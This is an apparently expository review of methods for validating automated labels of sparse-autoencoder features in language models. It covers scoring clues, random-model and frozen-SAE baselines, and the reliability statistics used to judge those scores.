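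Annotated datasets avoid the problem, but only for the concepts that people have annotated. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match SAE features to attributes that people have marked in images, such as a bird's striped belly, and score each match by F1. They subtract the score of an untrained SAE, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that matches by chance.

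### Is the label at fault, or the feature?

Puri and colleagues designed FADE to answer this by combining purity with three other scores. For *clarity*, the judge writes passages that fit the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural text. *Responsiveness* uses the same rated natural passages as purity and measures whether the feature activates more strongly on those that fit the label. Both scores equal $|2\,\text{AUC}-1|$, where the AUC is computed by ranking passages by activation, as in CoSy. The fourth score, *faithfulness*, concerns the feature's effect on the model's output.

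The pattern of scores can suggest whether the problem is in the label or the feature. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Clarity is low because generated sentences about belts don't make the feature fire. Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural passages with strong activations contain the word. A more specific label would solve the problem. Another feature's label captures its main concept, but purity is low because the feature also responds strongly to other things. This feature mixes several meanings, although FADE would allow a longer label that covered them all.

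Puri and colleagues also used FADE to test Choi and colleagues' labels for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Puri and colleagues attribute this to the explainer's training, which rewarded high simulation scores.

In Gemma 2 2B, SAE features had higher average purity than neurons (0.69 against 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). The SAE features were less mixed, but harder to describe precisely enough to generate text that activates them. GPT-4o mini, the judge in these tests, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on only 79% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as clear matches, so small differences between scores mean little. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) later adopted FADE's scores and, like FADE, discards the passages that the judge rates as ambiguous.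 A label's exact wording probably matters most for those passages.

Clarity may also be low because the feature fails to fire on text it should respond to, even though the label is right. FADE can't identify this cause. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests for it without using a label. They show GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that make a feature fire, have it write ten similar ones, and count how many of those also make the feature fire.

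Tian and colleagues applied this to an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the generated texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the texts doesn't explain these failures. People who didn't know which texts were which rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that really were examples. So for about 6% of these well-scored features, the problem was in the feature itself, and a broader or clearer label would not have fixed it. The true share could be higher, because they had to exclude about four-fifths of the features they sampled, which either fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passages were shortened.

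## Scores that can be earned without reading the label

A judge can score well for reasons unrelated to the label. In Messick's terms, this is construct-irrelevant variance. Researchers can test for it with a control condition, in which they remove one thing the score is supposed to depend on, leave the rest of the test unchanged, and see whether the score falls.

| Control | What researchers do | What a high score would mean |
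|---|---|---|
| Shuffled label | Give the judge another feature's label | The judge does not need the right label |
| Label-free rule | Replace the judge with a fixed rule that uses only how the test items were built | The items give the answers away |
| Untrained model | Train the SAE on a model with random weights | The score is no evidence that the model learned anything |
| Random feature directions | Fix part of the SAE at random values | The score is no evidence that the SAE found the model's own features |

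A label-free rule can show that the items contain a clue to the answer, but not that any judge used it. A shuffled label tests whether the judge uses such a clue, but can fail to detect it. For example, a judge told to look for vegetables in passages about tax law may answer no every time and score 0.5, even if the clue would have helped it with a label that fitted the passages.

### Clues in the test items

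In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (December 2026), Xupeng Chen wrote label-free rules for four public pipelines. The rules could use token positions, which tokens were marked, and which passage each token came from, but not the label or the text.

The clearest case is fuzzing on Neuronpedia, where the judge decides whether a label describes the marked tokens in a passage. A typical run has 20 passages that make the feature fire and five that don't. In each firing passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In each non-firing passage, it marks random tokens, and the number it marks is the average number of tokens with any activation in the firing passages, rounded up. That average includes tokens below the 30% threshold, so non-firing passages get more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. In one run, every non-firing passage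 had two marks and every firing passage had one, so a judge could have got all 25 answers right by counting marks, without reading the label.

Chen tested a rule that returns "no" if a passage has exactly the number of marks that the software gives non-firing passages, and "yes" otherwise. On 1,001 stored runs for 500 random features of an SAE on GPT-2 small, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The model judges averaged 0.838 on the same items. In all but one run, the judges were Llama 3.1 70B and the since-retired Gemini 2.0 Flash.

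The comparison is a little unfair because the rule uses a number that a judge would have to guess. A version without that number answers no to the passages with the most marks in the run and yes to the rest. It scored 0.905, and in a test that Chen specified in advance, on 500 new features, it scored 0.902 against the judges' 0.844. On 27 runs for features of Gemma 2 2B, the rule scored 0.981 with the number and 0.837 without it, against the judges' 0.794. Those runs were too few to establish that the version without the number was better than the judges.

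Neuronpedia stores the judges' answers but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks by rerunning the scoring software. This reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 runs, which is good evidence that the reconstructed marks are right. However, nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm which version of the software Neuronpedia used.

The other three pipelines are delphi, open-source software that grew out of work by Paulo and colleagues; SAEBench, a collection of SAE benchmarks; and the simulation test from OpenAI's 2023 study.

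| Pipeline | Clue in the items | Label-free rule | Rule | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, fuzzing | Non-firing passages have more marks | Count the marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| delphi, fuzzing | Every non-firing passage has a mark at the same point, three-quarters of the way through | Answer no if that token is marked | 0.978 | Not tested |
| SAEBench, detection | None in the marks, because there are none | None | – | – |
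| OpenAI, simulation | The files list the five strongest passages first | Predict 1 throughout those five and 0 elsewhere | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The scores in the last row are correlations averaged over 400 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and the judge is GPT-4, using labels it wrote. GPT-4 was not given the order of the passages, so it can't have used this clue. The rule scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

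The way passages are cropped can also reveal where a feature fires most strongly. Neuronpedia's stored passages for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of those where the feature fires, the strongest activation is on the middle token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations, which would be an excellent simulation score by the standards of the 2023 study.

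### Finding the passage and finding the word

Knowing which passages are strong earns so much because the simulation score pools the tokens of all passages into one correlation. Chen splits this correlation into a part from within passages and a part from between them:

$$r=\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)}\;r_{\text{within}}+\sqrt{v\,\hat v}\;r_{\text{between}}$$

The within-passage correlation, $r_{\text{within}}$, is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average from its tokens' values, so it depends on finding the right tokens within a passage. The between-passage correlation, $r_{\text{between}}$, is the correlation between the real and predicted passage averages, weighted by passage length. The quantity $v$ is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between passages, and $\hat v$ is the same share for the predictions.

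Suppose a test has two passages of four tokens each. The real activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 in the first and all zero in the second, so $v$ is 1/7. One simulator predicts 1 for every token of the first passage and 0 for every token of the second. Its predictions distinguish the passages but don't vary within them, so the left-hand term is zero and it scores $\sqrt{1/7}$, or 0.38. Another simulator predicts 8 for the third token of both passages and 0 for every other token. It predicts the right word in the first passage, but its predictions are the same for both passages, so the right-hand term is zero. Its $r_{\text{within}}$ is 0.71, and it scores $0.71\times\sqrt{6/7}$, or 0.65.

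A prediction that is constant within each passage can score at most $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is the share of the variance in activation that lies between passages. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, $\sqrt{v}$ averaged 0.288, so someone who knew only each passage's average activation would have easily outscored GPT-4.

If a feature fires only in legal documents, the label "legal documents" deserves credit for picking them out. But the pooled score doesn't separate credit for telling passages apart from credit for telling tokens apart. Chen's main judge was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Using GPT-4's labels on the same neurons, Jev scored 0.197, 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from telling passages apart and 0.010 from telling tokens apart.

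### Whether the clues change the results

Judges who could have scored well from the marks alone may still have used the label. To find out whether they had relied on the marks, Chen gave each non-firing passage the marks of a firing passage of the same length. The best possible rule based on marks has a balanced accuracy of $\tfrac12(1+D)$, where $D$ is the largest difference between how often firing and non-firing passages show any given pattern of marks. Matching the marks makes $D$ zero on average, and the counting rule's balanced accuracy fell as expected, from 0.969 to 0.499.

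Llama 3.1 70B, run locally, scored 0.861 on the original items, and matching the marks changed this by 0.001, so its score evidently did not come from the marks. Gemma 3 27B's score rose by 0.028, though a quarter of its replies were in a format that the software couldn't read.

Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used a different clue. In the same run, it accepted firing passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked. Llama's acceptance rate on the same passages fell by only 4 points, which is within the margin of error and suggests that they weren't simply harder to judge. Neither judge seemed to accept passages less often when they had the number of marks typical of non-firing ones.

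Most published comparisons depend on which label, feature or dictionary scores higher, so a clue that raised every score equally would do little harm. To check whether the ranking changed, Chen had Jev score 49 features on Neuronpedia's stored passages and on new passages from web text. The new passages were 64 tokens long and cut at random, so the strongest activation could be anywhere. The scores on stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.732 with those on new passages, and a lower correlation, 0.512, with the scores of the middle-token rule. Chen had decided in advance to report harm only if the correlation with the rule was clearly higher, so the test did not show any harm.

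This is weak reassurance, because nobody knows whether the test would detect a real reordering of the scores. When Chen planted a position clue in the passages of about half of the features, the test reported harm in none of 200 trials, but the clue had raised scores without changing their order much, so there was little harm to find. A comparison of two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B was also inconclusive. Paulo and colleagues had found that the dictionaries' fuzzing scores differed by 0.03. With Llama as the judge and GPT-4o mini's labels, matching the marks changed that gap by only 0.004, but Llama had not reproduced the published order even before the marks were matched.

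Jev's average score was 0.478 on the stored passages and 0.331 on the new ones. This gap may be due more to passage length than to the position clue, since the stored passages are much shorter. When Chen varied length and centring separately, cutting passages from 64 to 17 tokens raised scores by 0.084, while centring them on the strongest activation lowered scores by 0.006.

The new passages also provide the best evidence that judges can use labels. The middle-token rule scored only 0.003 on them. Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and it scored higher with the real label for 46 of the 49 features. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from within passages, so Jev earned most of its score by finding the right words. Llama 3.1 8B, prompted as a simulator in OpenAI's format, scored 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

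Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a label only if the judge beats the best label-free rule with the real label but not with a shuffled one. Llama fails this strict standard on the original fuzzing items, where the counting rule scored 0.969, but passes easily on the matched items, even though its own score is practically the same on both. A failure may therefore mean only that the items can't show whether the judge used the label.

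Clues in such passages are a bigger problem when researchers use the passages to train a simulator. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a feature in Neuronpedia's stored passages. On new features, the model scored 0.526, while a copy trained with every label left blank scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The model trained with labels scored only 0.193 on the passages cut at random.

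The study ends with four recommendations for benchmarks:

1. Report the best label-free rule beside every score.
2. Cut passages at random positions, and include the special token that marks the beginning of a text when computing activations.
3. Give non-firing passages marks drawn from the same distribution as those of firing passages.
4. Report the within-passage part of simulation scores.

The beginning-of-text token matters because GPT-2's internal state is abnormally large at the first position. When Chen recomputed activations for the stored passages, the median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.978 with the token and 0.082 without it.

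### Models that have learned nothing

Even a judge that relies entirely on the label can give high scores to features from a model that was never trained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several untrained versions. One had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another was randomized in the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. A third was the model before its first training step.

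Llama 3.1 70B Instruct wrote the labels and scored them by fuzzing, on 100 random features per SAE. In the larger models, labels for the trained and randomised versions had similar AUCs. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The paper lists 16 random features for each version of the largest model. By my calculation, their AUCs average 0.85 for the trained model and 0.87 for both versions with randomised weights. The four trained features from the two deepest layers in the sample average only 0.71. Four features are too few to prove anything, but deep-layer features tend to be more abstract and so harder to label. A score that rewards easy labels could favour the untrained model.

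A random network can have features that are easy to label because it still processes each word consistently. The word "vegetables" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and the random weights turn it into another list that still differs from those of other words. An SAE can detect these differences. Heap and colleagues tested the role of consistency with another control, in which every occurrence of a token got a new random list of numbers. The 16 features listed for that control average 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

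That control also helps address a doubt raised by Chen's study. Heap and colleagues built their fuzzing items with delphi, so the marks may have revealed the answers. If Llama had relied on the marks, it should also have scored above chance on the control.

Heap and colleagues measured how simple each feature was by the entropy of its activation over tokens, $-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$. The entropy is zero for a feature that fires on a single token and grows as the activation spreads out. It rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. Only the trained model had a group of features that fired on many different tokens and still scored well, a difference that the average score doesn't show.

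### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. Most of their experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and a dictionary of 73,728 features. They trained three restricted versions, each of which limits either the weights $w_i$, which determine when feature $i$ fires, or its direction $d_i$:

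- *Frozen decoder:* each direction $d_i$ keeps its random starting value.
- *Soft-frozen decoder:* each $d_i$ can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.
- *Frozen encoder:* each $w_i$ keeps its random starting value, and training sets only the threshold for firing and the directions.

GPT-4o mini wrote labels for 200 features per SAE and scored each label by detection on 50 passages where the feature fired and 50 where it didn't. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract). Scores were also close on two other tests. When single features were used to identify concepts such as sentiment, the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 and the frozen-decoder version 0.69. When features were changed to edit facts, the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 and the soft-frozen version 0.73. Korznikov and colleagues conclude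 that current metrics are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

This result is less damaging to labels than it sounds. A label describes when a feature fires, which depends on $w_i$, and both decoder-freezing versions learn $w_i$ freely. A label can be perfectly accurate even if the feature's $d_i$ is random, because the label doesn't describe $d_i$.

The soft-frozen directions are not very random either. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ to any direction at right angles to the start. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so almost every direction is nearly at right angles to a random start. Training can therefore move each direction a long way towards something meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the directions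 have practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given true feature, but a similarity of 0.6 may well be useful.

Only the frozen encoder makes the firing pattern itself random, and its features scored much worse. About 30% of them scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing scores 0.5 and the fully trained features averaged 0.90. So the detection score distinguished learned firing patterns from random ones, but imperfectly. The researchers ran the labelling experiment only once per SAE, so the 0.02 gap between the trained and soft-frozen versions could be chance. For the other metrics, they repeated training three times and found the fully trained SAE significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on identifying concepts and 20 of 30 on editing facts.

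Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new kind of SAE and comparing their scores with the new SAE's on each metric separately. They present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs.

### What a random baseline counts against

A feature can respond to a particular word even if the model has learned nothing about what the word means. Heap and colleagues found a feature in a fully randomised model whose label says that it responds to the word "vegetables". All five passages listed for it contain that word where it fires, and its AUC is 0.96. Another feature, in a model with random weights but trained embeddings, has a label about the ampersand and an AUC of 1. Both labels correctly describe what activates the features. They would be wrong only if someone took them to mean that the model had learned something about vegetables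 or punctuation.

However, some high-scoring labels in the random models don't match the passages listed for their features. One feature has the label "Polite expressions of gratitude" and an AUC of 0.946, yet in all five of its listed passages it fires on the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". Another has a label about the letters "ol" and an AUC of 0.926, but its passages contain "undaunted", "vaunted" and "haunted". Perhaps these features fire on several unrelated word fragments and the listed passages show only one of them. In that case the labels are incomplete, and the scores didn't reflect that. The random baselines therefore don't establish whether a label is right or wrong, so someone still has to compare each label with its feature's passages.

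The baselines cast more doubt on average scores as a measure of a dictionary's quality. Using a Pythia model with a billion parameters, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE so small that its reconstructions were clearly worse than the standard SAE's, but its labels scored about as well. Training another SAE on a hundredth of the usual data lowered the scores, mostly in deeper layers, so an average can reveal some poor SAEs but not others. Researchers who only want to compare dictionaries could do so without labels. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* adapts existing tests to score features directly, which keeps the explainer's mistakes out of the comparison but can't show whether any particular label is correct.

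The difference between describing a feature and showing what the model learned matters most to an auditor when the label is something like "deception". An untrained model produces gibberish and can't deceive anyone, but an SAE trained on it could still contain a feature that fires on the word "fraud". An explainer might label that feature "deception", and the label might score well on passages about fraud. If so, the same score in a trained model is no evidence that the model has a concept of deception.

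## Whether repeated runs and different raters agree

Even a judge that relies entirely on the label may score it differently the next time. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben and colleagues had Gemini Flash label one feature five times, each time from a new set of passages. The labels were nearly identical, and three of them were "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Yet the simulation scores ranged from -0.18 to 0.73, so a researcher who ran the pipeline only once might have called the label useless or excellent, depending on the run.

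*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reproduces when someone repeats the measurement. Classical test theory treats each observed score as the sum of a true score, which is the average over endless repetitions, and an error that changes every time. If $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance of the errors, reliability is

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

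Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences between features, so it depends on how much the features differ as well as on the noise. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, reliability is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the same noise gives a reliability of 0.2.

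A reliable score can still be invalid. For example, a rule that counts the marks in a fuzzing test returns the same score every time without using the label.

### Why percentage agreement misleads

The simplest way to compare two judges is to count how often they give the same answer. Suppose two judges decide whether each of 100 passages matches a label. Each says "match" 90 times, and they agree on 84 passages. That sounds good, but two judges who answered at random at those rates would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of passages. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

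$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In this case it is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.11. The judges agree on 82 matches but only 2 non-matches, so each accepts eight of the ten passages that the other rejects. If each had said "match" half the time, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

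Kappa compares two judges. *Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of judges, even if some of them skipped some items, and for ratings on a scale as well as yes-or-no answers:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole pool. For yes-or-no answers, the disagreement between two ratings is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For numbers, researchers usually take the squared difference, so a 2 and a 3 count as closer than a 2 and a 9. Alpha for the two judges above is 0.12.

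In real studies of features, the choice of statistic affects how well raters appear to agree. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), the model Qwen3-235B-Thinking and three psychologists separately judged 723 candidate features. The psychologists accepted 138 after discussing their disagreements, and the model accepted 103 of those, or 75%. But the model accepted 286 features in all, so the psychologists rejected nearly two-thirds of its choices. Those counts imply 70% raw agreement and a kappa of only 0.31. The researchers kept a psychologist in their final workflow to check the model's decisions.

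### Agreement between scores

For scores, which are numbers, the usual measure of reliability is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). It estimates the share of the total variance that lies between features and not between repeated scores of the same feature. With $k$ scores per feature, the simplest version is

$$\text{ICC}(1,1)=\frac{MS_b-MS_w}{MS_b+(k-1)\,MS_w}$$

$MS_w$ is the variance of each feature's scores, averaged over features, and $MS_b$ is $k$ times the variance of the features' average scores.

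Suppose three features score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in one run and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in another. $MS_b$ is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 and $MS_w$ is 0.045, so the ICC is −0.025/0.065 = −0.38. The ordinary correlation between the runs is 1, because every feature rose by the same amount. A true share of variance can't be negative, but its estimate is negative whenever $MS_w$ is larger than $MS_b$.

Whether the same shift in every label's score should count as error depends on how the scores are used. It doesn't affect someone who ranks features within one run. But someone who accepts only labels that score above 0.65 would reject all three after one run and accept all three after the other.

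### Varying one pipeline

Van der Ben and colleagues used the ICC to test which choices in the pipeline affect scores. Their features came from SAEs on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model. Gemini Flash did all the scoring and wrote the labels, except where the explainer was the thing they varied. Each test covered between 159 and 267 features and changed one choice:

- *Draw:* five random sets of ten passages, taken from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly, with a new label and a new score for each set.
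- *Corpus:* two collections of general text (the Pile and C4), Wikipedia, or computer code.
- *Explainer:* Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- *Wording:* the original label or one of three paraphrases by Gemini Flash.

The next table gives the ICCs for Pythia (before the slash) and Apertus (after it). Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
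|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Paraphrasing a label hardly affected its simulation and detection scores, which suggests that the judge's scores depend more on a label's meaning than on its exact words. The result was much the same when GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases instead of Gemini Flash, with ICCs of 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection. This check addresses a possible concern that Gemini Flash is unusually good at interpreting its own paraphrases.

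A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature may behave differently in code and in encyclopedia articles. For one feature, most of the corpora produced labels about bacteria and disease, while code produced one about computer viruses. All of these labels may be right if the feature responds to infection in general. Differences in feature behavior are a less convincing explanation for the Pile and C4. The two corpora are similar, but their lists of the ten best features by simulation score overlapped no more than expected by chance.

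A feature's label can also change substantially while its score stays similar. For one Apertus feature, the explainer labeled the feature as headings and titles when given passages from the Pile, and as assembly language when given code. The two labels' detection scores were 0.60 and 0.65.

### A shift shared by all features

The results for the draw look worst, with ICCs below zero for simulation and purity. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that repeated draws rank features less consistently than chance. A negative ICC doesn't show that, as the example with three features illustrates, and the average scores did shift from draw to draw:

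| Average score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Purity, Apertus | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Luck in the choice of passages can't explain this. If the software had drawn passages independently for each of the 239 Pythia features, luck would typically have moved the average simulation score by about 0.02, and it would not have given two unrelated models almost the same five averages. Something common to all features probably changed with each draw. For example, the software may have used one random seed per draw, and so picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list, in the same order. If the judge also tended to give higher numbers to passages near the start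 of a list, every feature's score would move in the same direction. Part of the variance the study attributes to the choice of examples may therefore come from a detail of the software.

The rankings were also unstable. A rough calculation from the published averages, standard deviations and ICC suggests that removing the common shift would raise the ICC for simulation on Pythia only to about 0.12. The lists of top features also changed, which a common shift can't cause. Two draws on Pythia shared, on average, fewer than one of their ten highest-scoring features for simulation, detection and purity, and about two for fuzzing. Chance alone would give about 0.4. Picking the ten best features from one run for closer study is therefore mostly a matter of luck.

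Detection had no such shift, and its average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the draws on Pythia. Individual features were still hard to tell apart, because the test was short and their scores were close. Each score came from 20 passages, so one changed answer moves it by 0.05, and the standard deviation of the scores was also about 0.05. Ties must have been common, which may be why changing the explainer left only about one of the top ten detection features on Pythia in place, despite an ICC of 0.75.

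Fuzzing scores averaged 0.54 on Pythia and 0.52 on Apertus across the draws, barely better than guessing. On Neuronpedia's fuzzing items, model judges averaged 0.84. The low ICCs are a good reason to distrust this version of fuzzing, but they may be weak evidence about versions on which judges score well.

### Pipeline choices and SAE designs

The same study compared three SAE designs (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard) and found that the choice of design generally affected scores less than the pipeline did. The four pipeline choices together accounted for at least 85% of the variance in every case. On Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variance in simulation scores, and the corpus accounted for 60% of the variance in detection scores. The SAE design accounted for 15% of the variance in detection scores on Apertus, where BatchTopK averaged 0.70 and the other two designs 0.62, and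 for 3% or less everywhere else.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast. They add up to about 100% with no share for differences between features, so they compare the sources of variation only with each other. They also seem to measure different things for different sources. Wording accounts for 57% of the variance in fuzzing on Apertus, although the averages for the four wordings differ by only 0.014, so that figure must include changes in individual features' scores. Because the three SAEs have different features, the share for SAE design can reflect only differences between averages.

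The largest gap between designs in average simulation score on Pythia was 0.15, but a new draw could move the average by 0.6. A researcher comparing two SAEs therefore needs to test both with the same corpus, draws and judge, and to repeat the comparison with several draws.

The results may not extend to other pipelines, because Van der Ben and colleagues used one judge throughout and one layer of each model. They also mostly varied one choice at a time, so they couldn't determine, for example, whether the explainer matters more for code than for ordinary prose. They recommend that researchers report the corpus, the number of draws, how they selected passages, the explainer's version and at least one measure of stability.

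### How many draws would be enough

Averaging several scores cancels out some of the error. The *Spearman-Brown formula* predicts the reliability of an average of $n$ scores from the reliability $\rho$ of one:

$$\rho_n=\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{\rho_n\,(1-\rho)}{\rho\,(1-\rho_n)}$$

For detection on Pythia, the ICC across draws was 0.178. Reaching 0.75 would take 3 × 0.822/0.178 = 13.9 draws, which rounds up to 14. The next table applies the formula to the other positive estimates and to the ends of their 95% confidence intervals.

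| Score | ICC for one draw | Draws needed for 0.75 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, Pythia | 0.349 | 6 | 5 to 8 |
| Detection, Pythia | 0.178 | 14 | 10 to 21 |
| Fuzzing, Apertus | 0.162 | 16 | 10 to 34 |
| Detection, Apertus | 0.071 | 40 | 20 to 212 |

For simulation and purity, the estimated reliability is below zero, so the formula gives no usable number.

The formula assumes that the draws are interchangeable and that their errors are independent and equally large. Fourteen draws of ten passages from a pool of 100 must reuse some passages, so their errors would not be fully independent. Averaging would not remove errors that the judge makes every time. Each draw also produced a new label, so the average would describe how well this pipeline labels the feature, not how good any one label is. To score one label reliably, a researcher would keep it fixed and test it on new passages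 each time. The study didn't measure how much scores vary in that case.

Some published ICCs already measure the reliability of an average rating. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.996 for nine people who rated chatbot answers, which is the reliability of the average of all nine. The typical correlation between two raters was 0.967, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts to 0.996 for nine. These people agreed very well, but averaging can hide poor agreement. If single ratings had a reliability of only 0.5, the average of nine would still reach 0.9.

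Unreliable scores also correlate less with everything else, an effect called *attenuation*. If two measures have reliabilities $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ and their errors are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

With one draw per feature, detection scores on Pythia could correlate at most at √0.178 = 0.42 with a perfectly reliable measure of the same thing. Detection and fuzzing scores from single draws could correlate at most at √(0.178 × 0.349) = 0.25, even if both tests measured exactly the same quality. A low correlation between two tests may therefore be due only to both being too short. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates the true correlation, but if the reliabilities are uncertain, the estimate can be far off and can even exceed 1.

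### Separating the sources of error

A single reliability figure doesn't show what to repeat. *Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues developed in 1972, splits the error into parts for each source. Suppose several judges score labels from several draws. If the aim is to rank features, and every feature gets the same $n_d$ draws and $n_j$ judges, the reliability of the average is

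$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{fd}^2}{n_d}+\dfrac{\sigma_{fj}^2}{n_j}+\dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_d n_j}}$$

The variance between features is $\sigma_f^2$. The term $\sigma_{fd}^2$ measures how much the differences between features change from draw to draw, $\sigma_{fj}^2$ measures how much they change from judge to judge, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining error variance.

Suppose these variances are 4, 8, 2 and 0. One draw and one judge give a reliability of 4/14, or 0.29. Ten draws and one judge raise it to 4/6.8, or 0.59, while one draw and ten judges raise it only to 0.33. Extra draws help most at first, but with a single judge the reliability can't exceed 4/6, or 0.67, because that judge's preferences affect every score. Van der Ben and colleagues used one judge, so their data can't show what this limit is for real labels.

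When labels are judged against a pass mark, the error also includes shifts that affect all features equally, such as differences in average score between draws. The same data can therefore be reliable enough to rank features but not to decide which labels are good enough to use.

### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

Some of the variation in scores between runs may come from the explainer. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose leave the explainer out. In their *intruder test*, a rater sees five passages of 32 tokens. The feature fires at similar strength on four of them, and the rater has to find the intruder, on which it doesn't fire. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The four passages have marks on the tokens where the feature fires, and the intruder has marks on random tokens, so the marks might give clues, as they do in fuzzing.

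Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from SAEs for SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They were right 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the top tenth of a feature's activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. People can therefore often recognise what a feature responds to without any label.

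Five models took the same test in 2025. Llama 3.1 8B got only 27% right, and its accuracies across features correlated with human accuracies at 0.64. For the other four models (Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ 32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the correlations were 0.77 to 0.84 with humans and 0.85 to 0.91 with each other.

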